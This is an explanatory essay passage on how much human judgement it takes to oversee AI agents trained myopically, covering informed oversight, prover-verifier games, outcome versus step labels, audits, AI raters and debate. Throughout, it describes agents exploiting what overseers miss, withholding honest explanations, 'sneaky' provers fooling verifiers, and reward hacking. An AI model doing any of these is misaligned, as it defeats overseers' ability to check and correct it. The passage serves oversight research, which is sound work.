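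Even if the drift never became dangerous, it would still make judging take longer. Longer explanations take more time to read, and an overseer who can no longer trust them has to go back to the four papers. An explanation that saves eleven minutes early in training might save no time later.

### What the agent knows and the judge doesn't

An overseer can also misjudge a step because the agent knows something about it that they don't. Christiano calls the task of avoiding this *informed oversight*, and gives the example of an agent that has to produce original art. A painting may look original to an overseer who has never seen the work it copies. To judge it properly, the overseer would need to know which paintings the agent drew on.

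The same could happen in the iron supplement review. Suppose the agent notices that two papers report on the same patients, but adds both to its table as separate trials. The overseer sees two respectable papers and approves. The overseer could inspect both papers, but would notice the double counting only by comparing their recruitment dates and hospitals.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A strong agent $B$ oversees a weaker agent $A$. When $A$ produces an action $y$, $B$ gives it a reward $B(y)$, which is meant to estimate its real value $U(y)$. If this estimate is efficient relative to $A$, then from $A$'s point of view, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the real value. Roughly, this means that $A$ can't predict the overseer's mistakes:

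$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[B(y)-U(y)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every action } y$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an average given everything $A$ knows. An overseer can make large mistakes and still meet this condition, as long as the agent can't predict which actions the overseer will overrate. But if the agent knows that the overseer never checks for shared patients, it knows of an action whose reward is higher than its value. This can happen even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent, because the agent may know a fact that the overseer doesn't.

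A shorter step limits what the agent can discover within that step, but it doesn't remove this difference in knowledge, because the agent may have learned about the shared patients two hours earlier or from its training data. An overseer could look through a log of the papers the agent has opened, but Christiano thinks it is much harder to recover information that a model memorised during training.

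Refusing to approve any action the overseer doesn't understand would reduce capability. Christiano also points out that actions don't divide neatly into those people understand and those they don't, since any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others they have missed.

Christiano has also considered rewarding the agent for informative explanations, by adding a bonus for the explanation to the overseer's score for the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this can backfire when an honest explanation makes the action look worse. Some invented numbers for the two papers show the problem:

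| What the agent does | Score for the action | Bonus for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both papers and says nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Counts both papers and reveals that they share patients | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Counts one paper and explains why | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The agent does best by saying nothing. The bonus can also lead it to choose actions because they are easy to explain. For example, a mediocre action that scores 0.5 and earns a bonus of 0.3 would beat an excellent one that scores 0.7 but that the agent can't explain.

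Saunders suggests that the overseer score the action before reading its explanation, but remember all earlier explanations. The bonus should reward only information that is new to the overseer. The first time the agent counts both papers and admits that they share patients, it earns 0.8 for the action and 0.3 for the explanation, a total of 1.1. The next time, the overseer knows to check for shared patients, so the action scores 0.2 and the same explanation earns nothing, which makes counting one paper the better choice. Because each action is a separate episode, the agent gains nothing by saving its explanation for later.

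This scheme initially gives the highest reward to the bad action, and Saunders acknowledges several other difficulties. The agent earns the bonus only once for each kind of explanation, which makes explaining hard to learn. It may also be able to deceive the overseer for some time before it can explain how it does so. The method works only if an explanation helps the overseer recognise similar tricks in future. It would also take more human effort, because every overseer would have to learn from the explanations given to all the others, and the list of things to check would keep growing.

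### Training a model to be checkable

Designers could train a model to produce work that is easy to check instead of relying on explanations. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics problems.

The researchers first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions the model wrote before this training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve, where the overseer most needed to catch mistakes.

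Kirchner and colleagues then used a *prover-verifier game* to keep the solutions legible. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers then train a new verifier on solutions that include the sneaky prover's latest ones, and repeat the process for several rounds. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect one that a sneaky prover can write.

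In later rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no humans took part in the training game. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. The game thus mainly prevented the loss of legibility that came from training only for correctness. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

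The legible model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. The method worked when the verifier was smaller than the prover and had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computation in its initial training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for the verifier to check reliably.

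In another version of the experiment, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was correct. This is closer to approval, where reward comes mainly from an overseer's opinion. In each round, the researchers kept training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. This generally took longer in later rounds, as the verifier became harder to fool. But they found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, again in a flawed pilot study. The drift that Byrnes predicts occurred here, at least with a small AI model as the judge.

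The successful version avoided this because the researchers knew the correct answer to every training problem. There is no known correct answer to whether to delete four trials at 11:30. Designers could wait to see whether the finished report was good, but using that result to reward the step would bring back the incentives that MONA is meant to remove. Alternatively, they could train on problems with known answers and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to other work. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might work if the problems were varied enough, but they tested only one kind.

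### One model to solve and another to explain

The legibility tax may come from training one model both to solve a problem and to make its solution legible. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into something people can check. They also worried that training a model's own reasoning to look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

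Kim and Lee put this division into practice in 2026. They first trained a solver only for correctness, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the models' accuracy was:

| Model | Correct answers |
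|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single model probably exaggerates the benefit, because that model had to write its solution without reasoning privately first. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models and did not test the solutions on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organised over the rounds, which might save an overseer time.

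A perfect translation of this kind could let the overseer judge the step more quickly, but it would not reveal how the solver reached its answer. The training requires the translator to preserve the answer but lets it support that answer with a different argument. The translator could justify deleting the four trials with a clear, checkable argument about anaemia, even if the solver had deleted them because they were awkward to summarise.

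An overseer who does want to follow the reasoning may find it harder with some capable models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected more than 84,000 reasoning traces, the text that models write before they answer, from 12 openly available models. They gave two much weaker models the beginning of each trace, then gradually more of it, and measured how often the weaker models could get the right answer from there. To do this they cut the traces into sentences, which avoids the harder question of where one step of reasoning ends. The results for six of the models show how much they differed:

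| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 4th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 11th |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th | 2nd (tied) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 12th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 1st |

Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was only −0.39. The most accurate model was among the least helpful, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was both accurate and the most helpful, so greater capability doesn't have to make reasoning harder to follow.

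The three most helpful models in the table also wrote some of the longest traces. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, which would take a person about 17 minutes to read, while Gemma-3-12B's averaged 686 tokens, or about two minutes. A short trace saves reading time but may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. The ranking stayed fairly similar when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

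Their main test used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it showed whether a weaker model could build on correct reasoning. An overseer also has to notice when the reasoning is wrong. In a separate test, the measure helped predict how well weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic. It was less useful for reasoning that relied on facts, which is most of what the overseer of an evidence review would have to check.

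## How many judgements training needs and who can supply them

The human effort needed for training depends on how many judgements people make and how long each one takes. Most of the evidence on how many judgements are needed comes from mathematics, where a language model solves a problem in several written steps. The trajectory here is the whole solution.

### Counting labels

Suppose a model writes $n$ solutions to each of $N$ problems, and an average solution has $m$ steps. Judging every step takes $Nnm$ labels, while judging only the final results takes $Nn$. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) gives both counts for the Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers into 24 using arithmetic, and for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, each with one known answer.

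| | Problems | Solutions | Steps per solution | Step labels needed | Outcome labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 900 | 90,000 | 4.01 | 360,914 | 90,000 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 747,300 | 4.50 | 2,619,923 | 7,473 |

The Game of 24 needs four times as many step labels as outcome labels, simply because its solutions have about four steps. In GSM8K the gap is 350-fold, because once someone has written down the answer to a problem, a computer can check all 100 solutions against it. (The same check covers the last step of each solution, so the step labels come to somewhat less than $Nnm$.)

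Neither gap measures human effort. In the Game of 24, a program labelled the steps by listing every possible solution, and a program can check the final answers too. In GSM8K, OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the steps. At ten seconds per label, one person would have needed about 7,300 hours to do the same. The counts also treat every label as separate work, although someone who marks four steps of a solution reads it only once.

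### Stopping at the first error

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label solutions to competition mathematics problems. The labellers marked the steps of each solution in order and stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution.

Judging every step takes 11 times as many judgements as judging each solution once, but without an answer key the work is nearly the same. A person has to read every step to call a solution correct and has to find a mistake to call it wrong, so the only extra work is marking where the first mistake is. With an answer key, the outcome label takes almost no human effort, and nearly all the effort goes into the step labels. Step labels can therefore take anywhere from about the same effort as outcome labels to several hundred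 times as much, depending mostly on whether someone already knows the answer.

Most agent tasks fall in between. The iron supplement review has no answer key, but a rater can judge the finished report without reading the 2,880 actions behind it. This saves time, but the rater may miss a trial the agent wrongly excluded at 9:10.

Judging only up to the first error also suits proofs better than agents. A false line usually makes the rest of a proof worthless, but an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. Under myopic training, the only reward for going back is the overseer's approval of that step, so the agent won't learn to recover from mistakes unless the overseer keeps judging after the first one.

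Labellers can save more time by choosing which solutions to judge. Lightman and colleagues looked for solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each must contain a mistake the model missed, so labelling it teaches the model something new. They estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The estimate came from a smaller experiment in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, and the method needs an answer key to identify wrong answers.

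In the same smaller setting, Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of labelling identical sets of solutions. Step labels gave the best reward models at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model came second, and checking only the final answer came last. Answer checking produces false positives, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The comparison shows that step labels contain useful extra information, but not how much human time that information is worth.

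### What outcome labels can teach

An earlier comparison was more favourable to outcome labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that on GSM8K, outcome labels alone led to about as many correct final answers as step labels did, with much less labelling. An overseer who cares only about the answer could do without step labels here. Getting the reasoning right as well required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. The best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

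Yu and colleagues explain how a model can learn about steps from outcomes alone. During training, every partial solution gets the label of the finished solution it belongs to. If 100 solutions begin with the same two steps and 30 of them end correctly, the best score for those two steps is 0.3. The model therefore learns to estimate the chance that a partial solution will end correctly. This is the kind of value function that a far-sighted overseer would need.

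This can work better than step labels if the step labels answer the wrong question. Suppose the four numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Calculating 4 − 3 = 1 is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24. Yu and colleagues trained three scoring models and used each to guide a search that generated 20 candidates at every stage and kept the best four:

| Question that the labels answered | Game of 24 solved | GSM8K solved |
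|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 78.7% | 69.0% |
| Is this step correct? | 24.0% | 69.2% |
| Is this step correct, and does it help? | 77.7% | 70.7% |

In GSM8K a correct step nearly always helps, so the two kinds of step label agreed 98.6% of the time. In the Game of 24 they agreed only 56.9% of the time, and a model that scored steps only on correctness was a poor guide. Whoever gives approval in MONA has to answer the question in the last row. Yu and colleagues point out that answering it takes more human labour than checking correctness, because the labeller also has to judge where the step leads.

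Designers could avoid collecting step labels by learning approval from outcomes, but the resulting value function would reflect how the agent itself tends to finish the task, including any tricks it uses. In the checklist example, reports scored against an easy checklist do better, so the value function would give the easy checklist a high score. The agent would learn this hack even under myopic training.

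### Do we need to verify step by step?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares how many trajectories an algorithm needs when it sees only the total reward for each one with how many it needs when it sees the reward for every step. It concludes that, under standard assumptions, seeing only the total reward is not much worse.

Their method is to work out the step rewards from the totals. Suppose the iron supplement agent searches either thoroughly or quickly, then analyses the trials either carefully or hastily, and raters score only the finished reports:

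| | Careful analysis | Hasty analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough search | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Quick search | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The table shows that a thorough search is worth 0.2 more than a quick one, and a careful analysis 0.3 more than a hasty one, even though nobody has judged the steps individually. With many steps and noisy scores, the algorithm uses least-squares regression to find the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals. It can then pass these rewards to any method that expects step labels.

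The main theorem limits how wrong the inferred rewards can be about a new agent. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that agent $\pi$ really earns, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the inferred rewards predict. With high probability, and ignoring constants,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{D}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the number of trajectories with an outcome label. $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions the algorithm chooses from, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage, and it is large if the new agent often does things that the agent in the data rarely did.

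To keep this limit on the error the same, $D$ has to grow with the cube of $T$. Going from 16 half-hour steps to 480 one-minute steps would multiply the number of trajectories needed by 27,000 if $C$ stayed fixed. This is a large increase, but theorists had feared exponential growth, which would soon require more trajectories than anyone could collect. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a sequence of 16, it is 65,536 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. The theorem compares the agents on single actions instead of whole trajectories, so the factor in this example is only two.

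It can do this because different trajectories pass through the same situations. The regression might score a search too high and the analysis that follows too low, so that the errors cancel. But if many different searches lead to the same situation, and many different analyses follow from it, the errors can't cancel in every combination unless they are nearly constant, and a constant error doesn't change which search scores highest.

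The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates in $\mathcal R$.
- The data cover the situations and actions that matter to the new agent.
- Somebody has collected the data in advance, so the agent doesn't gather new data as it learns.

Coverage is the hardest of these for language models to satisfy. An agent's situation usually includes all the text it has read and written, so two trajectories that differ in one early sentence never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if each token counts as an action, coverage of single actions becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole trajectories. The exponential growth can then return.

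The theorem also doesn't address the two main problems that step length creates. It counts trajectories rather than human time, and judging the outcome of a day's work may take someone hours. It also assumes that the total reward is the right thing to maximise, so if raters reward easy checklists, the step rewards inferred from their judgements will too.

Jia and colleagues also studied a common way to generate step rewards automatically, in which an agent finishes the task many times from each point and its results are recorded. They prove that the *advantage* of an action is a safe reward. The advantage is how much better the agent does after that action than it does on average from the same situation. Using the raw expected result instead can teach the wrong behaviour, because ordinary RL adds up the rewards and may favour a path through situations that merely look promising. Myopic optimisation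 doesn't add up rewards across steps, so the two rewards would favour the same action at each step. But both depend on how attempts turned out, so they carry the same risk of hacking as any other approval based on outcomes.

### Where outcome labels run out

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later improved the method and proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case under the same kind of assumptions. With the improved method, the error stays a constant share of the highest possible total if the number of trajectories grows with $T^2$ instead of $T^3$. They say that having only outcome labels adds one factor of $T$. If that factor applies to the number of trajectories, training with outcome labels and training with step labels need roughly the same number of labels overall,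 because each trajectory with step labels needs $T$ of them.

Learning can require far more data if the reward isn't a sum. Suppose a report is useful only if every step was right, just as a combination lock opens only if every digit is right. A failed attempt at the lock reveals almost nothing about any one digit. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm learning from existing data may then need a number of trajectories proportional to $2^T$, even when the coverage of single actions is good. With two options per step, $2^T$ is 65,536 for 16 steps and far more than anyone could collect for 480. Step labels avoid this problem by showing which steps were right.

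*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a fundamental gap between outcome feedback and step feedback for agents that collect their own data. On some problems, methods that work well with step feedback fail badly with outcome feedback alone.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, for instance because the agent corrects the mistake or makes a new one. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, only about $\eta^{k}$ is left after $k$ steps. Emadi's example is a factory with 50 stages that tests 10,000 finished silicon wafers. With $\eta$ at 0.85, the tests can reveal problems only in roughly the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. With $\eta$ at 0.90, the tests could reveal problems up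 to 72 stages back, which is more than the factory has, so testing at the end is enough.

More data helps little. With $\eta$ at 0.85, doubling the number of wafers extends the reach by only about four stages. Running many attempts from the same point also has limited benefit, because their results are usually correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, a thousand attempts provide no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi shows that inspections should be evenly spaced if every stage blurs the signal equally, and closer together where the signal fades faster. The number of inspections needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the process.

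Emadi's results are consistent with those of Jia and colleagues. Emadi notes that the coverage assumption behind the 2025 theorem fails in these long chains, where $C$ grows exponentially with length. It is an empirical question whether an agent's work is more like a sum of separate contributions or a chain that one mistake can break, and many office tasks are probably a mixture of the two.

None of these results is about myopic training. Outcome labels can replace step labels only if a later reward can reinforce earlier steps, and MONA prevents this. So a designer who uses MONA needs an approval score, from a person or a substitute, for every step used to train the agent.

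### Auditing a random fraction

In Karnofsky's version of the method, people audit only a small fraction of the proposed steps, and the agent keeps working between audits. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the system may run the same thinking several times to produce alternative proposals for the auditor to compare.

Auditing 2% of one-minute steps takes about 10 judgements in an eight-hour day instead of 480. As long as the agent can't predict which steps people will audit, it still does best by making every step look good. But it learns nothing from the unaudited steps. If it needs 10,000 judgements to learn the task, collecting them takes about 1,040 days of agent work instead of 21. Each judgement is probably more informative when they are spread out, since neighbouring minutes of one day resemble each other, but auditing mainly reduces the human time needed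 per day of agent work, rather than the human time needed for the agent to learn a given amount.

Random audits are also bad at finding rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one in 1,000 trajectories and people audit 1% of steps, they will see it on average once in 100,000 trajectories.

Each audit may also take longer, because an auditor who arrives at a random moment in an eight-hour day has, on average, four hours of history to catch up on. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The auditor can't tell whether this is a good idea without understanding much of the design so far.

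Byrnes argues that the auditor has to be able to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from among a thousand or a million similar ones. Recognising a reasonable proposal isn't enough, because training rewards whatever scores best. Byrnes expects this to take about as much work as redoing the project up to that point, unless people accept an agent that can't use much context.

Even this would not be enough for some proposals. Suppose an AI proposes to spend $225 on a laser-safety standard, saying it is unsure about one of the rules. The auditor can work out whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. The AI may already know the rule and have learned that such requests score well.

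These objections are strongest for long projects in which much of the useful knowledge is never written down. They matter less if the agent keeps good notes or the task consists of many short pieces.

### Correcting a cheap reward

Christiano's *semi-supervised RL* tries to make use of the steps that nobody judges. The agent receives a cheap automatic reward $R$ for every attempt. In a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts, the overseer also gives an approval score $A$, and the agent receives an additional reward of $(A-R)/\varepsilon$. The average reward is then

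$$R+\varepsilon\cdot\frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}=A$$

On average, the agent gets the same score as it would if the overseer judged every attempt. Suppose an automatic checker gives an easy checklist 0.9, the overseer would give it 0.6, and the overseer judges 2% of attempts. The agent gets 0.9 − 0.3/0.02, or −14.1, when the overseer judges an attempt and 0.9 the other 98% of the time, which averages to the overseer's 0.6.

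The method makes the reward noisy. In this example the reward's standard deviation is 2.1, many times larger than the differences between checklists that the agent has to learn. If the checker had been wrong by only 0.03, the standard deviation would have been 0.21. The method therefore saves human time only if the checker's reward is close to the one the overseer would give.

Christiano suggests improving the automatic reward by training a model to predict the overseer's score from everything available, including $R$. The agent receives this prediction as its reward at every step, and the overseer corrects it in a fraction of cases roughly equal to the model's typical error. If predictions are usually off by 0.05, the overseer judges about one step in twenty, or 24 one-minute steps in a day. The overseer can also pick the cases that would most improve the model's predictions.

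Christiano hopes the human effort would then depend on how hard it is to learn what people approve of, not on how hard the task is. If so, the extra cost would become a small part of training a very capable agent. As a rule of thumb, an overseer who costs ten times as much as running the agent should judge fewer than a tenth of the agent's attempts. Christiano presents this as a realistic goal rather than a proven result, and adds that the need to catch errors an agent could exploit sets the real minimum number of judgements.

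The calculation also assumes that the training algorithm corrects the agent fifteen times as strongly for a reward of −14.1 as for a reward of −0.1, because −14.1 is fifteen times as far below the common reward of 0.9. Many algorithms clip or rescale extreme values to keep training stable. This would weaken the rare corrections more than the common reward, and the agent might then learn to write easy checklists.

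### Learned approval

If designers leave out the corrections and let a model predict all the scores, they get an ordinary reward model. This can save people a lot of time. In early experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. People still have to provide the initial labels, and usually more as the agent's behaviour changes.

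Using a model to supply the judgements adds a new danger, because the model may make the same mistake every time and the agent can learn to exploit it. With MONA, such a mistake can still produce a single-step hack. It can also make a multi-step hack possible again if the judging model has learned to approve of the hack's early steps.

Heath's pilots in Camera Dropbox are the most direct test so far of learned approval with MONA. The agent never hacked but rarely completed its task. The best run used only 512 training examples, although Heath also tried 2,048. Most settings had only one run each, so chance could easily explain which one came out best, and the result is at most weak evidence that the number of labels wasn't the main problem.

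Heath questions whether MONA kept these agents safe, since the learned scores may have been too weak to teach them anything, good or bad. A longer run could produce a competent agent, a hacking agent or neither. Heath says learned approval brings back the problem of oversight in another form, because the learned model is an imperfect substitute for what people want.

### AI raters

Designers can also ask a general language model to judge each step, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their two language-model experiments. People still write the instructions and check a sample of the results. This method made it feasible for Yu and colleagues to get step labels for nearly 750,000 GSM8K solutions. They gave GPT-4 the question, the correct answer and the solution, and asked it to mark each step as correct, incorrect or unnecessary.

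Three master's-level students labelled 116 of the solutions to check GPT-4's work. They agreed with each other 88–91% of the time and with GPT-4 86–87% of the time. By this measure the model was nearly as good as another student. But these were school problems, and GPT-4 was given the right answer. An average rate of agreement also can't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. If an AI rater always fails to detect when two papers report on the same patients, it may agree with people on almost every step and still train the agent to double-count trials.

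AI raters might learn to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads a solution, writes its thoughts and predicts whether the outcome is correct. Training rewards only the prediction. The paper proves that the thoughts must contain information about the individual steps if the outcome is hard to guess from a glance at the solution, the predictions are accurate, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct.

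A mathematics problem can meet all three conditions. The last often fails for an agent, because a sensible email may get no reply and a careless search may happen to find the right paper. The rater could then predict outcomes well without learning much about which steps were good. Its judgements would also reflect any flaws in how people scored the outcomes.

### Debate over a single step

AI systems could also examine the whole trajectory and ask a person about only one part of it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses versions in which the debaters narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it with very few judgements.

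Suppose one debater claims that 480 steps of analysis lead to a certain conclusion, and the other disagrees. They can first compare their results at step 240. If they agree there, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After halving the disputed section about nine times, they have found a single step where they start from the same point and reach different results, and the person judges only that step. For a task twice as long, the debaters need one more round, but the person still makes one judgement.

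Debate therefore saves the most human effort when a trajectory is long and each part is easy to check. In the 2023 protocols, an honest debater doesn't need vastly more computation than the task takes, even against a dishonest opponent that has far more computation available. But someone must be able to divide the task into steps that a person can judge separately. When the steps involve uncertain human judgements, the guarantee holds only if small changes in those judgements don't change the conclusion much.

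A dishonest debater might also break a false claim into so many parts that neither the honest debater nor the person can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes a protocol to counter this. One debater divides the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to locate the mistake. The protocol's guarantee again requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in these estimates.

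For MONA, the debaters would argue about whether a step is worth taking before anyone sees its results, so debate could in principle supply approval without using later outcomes. But a long calculation doesn't settle whether a busy researcher will answer an email, and the debaters may be unable to reduce that question to anything a person can check. Debate's guarantees are mathematical, and they depend on the judge answering the last small question correctly.

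### Why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step rewards while developing its reasoning model R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because AI labels may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. And when a learned reward model scores the steps, the agent learns to exploit it, so the developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found step-level models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

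These practical objections come from a team that had tried the method, and they apply to most of the ways of saving human judgement described above. But R1 learned largely from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Outcome labels have their greatest advantage on such problems, as with the 350-fold gap in GSM8K. DeepSeek also wanted better performance from ordinary RL, and did not test whether short steps with myopic training prevent hacking. Steps may be easier to define for agents than they were for DeepSeek, because agents' work contains natural breaks such as sending an email or submitting a form.

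DeepSeek later put more effort into judging reasoning when it turned to mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), experts scored a first set of proofs, and a model learned from these scores to grade new ones. A further check tested whether the faults it reported were real. In the last rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the experts. Each proof still received one score for the whole argument, so DeepSeek did not have to decide where one step ended and the next began.

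## Choosing a step length on a fixed budget

Experts can read a whole proof, so DeepSeek never had to decide how to divide one into steps. Few people could read an agent's whole day of work with the same care, so a designer with limited hours of human judgement has to decide how much work each judgement should cover. Overseers spend most of their time finding out what is going on if the steps are very short, and checking actions that are far apart against each other if the steps are very long.

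### The cheapest way to judge a whole day

In the earlier formula, judging a step of $L$ minutes takes about $a+bL+dL^2$ minutes of human time, for grasping the situation, reading and cross-checking. A trajectory of $T$ minutes contains $T/L$ steps, so judging all of them takes

$$C(L)=\frac{T}{L}\,\big(a+bL+dL^2\big)=T\left(\frac{a}{L}+b+dL\right)$$

Reading takes $bT$ minutes whatever the step length, because the overseers read the same record either way. Shorter steps raise the fixed part, $aT/L$, and longer steps raise the cross-checking part, $dLT$. The total is lowest where these two parts are equal:

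$$L=\sqrt{a/d}$$

Suppose the agent works for 480 minutes, $a$ is 9, $b$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0.01. These numbers are invented.

| Step length | Judgements in the day | Minutes for each judgement | Total minutes of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 9.2 | 4,421 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 10.3 | 984 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 14.3 | 456 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 24 | 384 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 57 | 456 |
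| 480 minutes | 1 | 2,409 | 2,409 |

Steps of 30 minutes take the least human time to judge. One-minute steps take more than eleven times as much, and a single judgement of the whole record takes more than six times as much. Even with 30-minute steps, people spend 80% as long judging the work as the agent spent doing it. Judging 1,000 eight-hour days of work would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

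Halving or doubling the best length adds only 19% to the total. A designer who underestimates $d$ by a factor of four will choose steps only twice the best length, because the formula takes a square root. This tolerance is useful because existing studies of judging time don't establish precise values for any of the three numbers. The values in the earlier example of judging times, which were also invented, would give a best length of 63 minutes.

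If $d$ is 0, so that nobody has to check how distant actions fit together, longer steps always take less total time to judge. With the other numbers unchanged, judging the day in half-hour steps would take 240 minutes, and judging it all at once would take 105. Short steps would then be justified only if they made the judgements more accurate. The formula assumes that an overseer can reach the required accuracy at any length by spending enough time, which may be false for long steps. An overseer who doesn't know that two papers can report on the same patients may miss the double counting even after studying the record for a week.

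### Harder predictions make longer steps cheaper

Myopic training raises $a$ because overseers have to predict what each step will lead to. This was Ngo's main objection to the cost of myopic training. Predicting how one minute of work will affect the final report may take as long as predicting the effect of half an hour. If the extra predicting raises $a$ from 9 to 36, the step length that minimises total judging time doubles to 60 minutes, and judging the day takes 672 minutes instead of 384. With one-minute steps, it would take more than 17,000 minutes.

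Prediction probably gets easier towards the end of the day, when less work remains. If prediction time is proportional to the remaining work, the cheapest step length is the same as if every step needed as much prediction time as one that ends halfway through the day.

The foresight that MONA requires makes longer steps cheaper, but they also leave more room for the single-step hacks that MONA can't prevent. A designer who considers only cost will therefore choose steps that are too long to be safe.

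### What 10,000 minutes can buy

People don't have to judge every step. In myopic training, the score for 9:00 to 9:30 affects only what the agent learns about that half hour, so the score is useful even if nobody judges the rest of the day. A designer with 10,000 minutes of human time, about a month of one person's work, can spread the judgements over many trajectories:

| Step length | Judgements | Agent work judged |
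|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,085 | 18 hours |
| 30 minutes | 416 | 208 hours |
| 480 minutes | 4 | 32 hours |

Four judgements are very few to learn from. Each covers a whole day, so the algorithm can't separate the effect of good searching in the morning from that of good writing in the afternoon.

One-minute steps give the most judgements on a fixed budget, but they aren't always best, because each judgement may teach the agent little. A score for one minute of scrolling may be almost the same whatever the agent did, and several scores from the same morning may repeat much of the same information.

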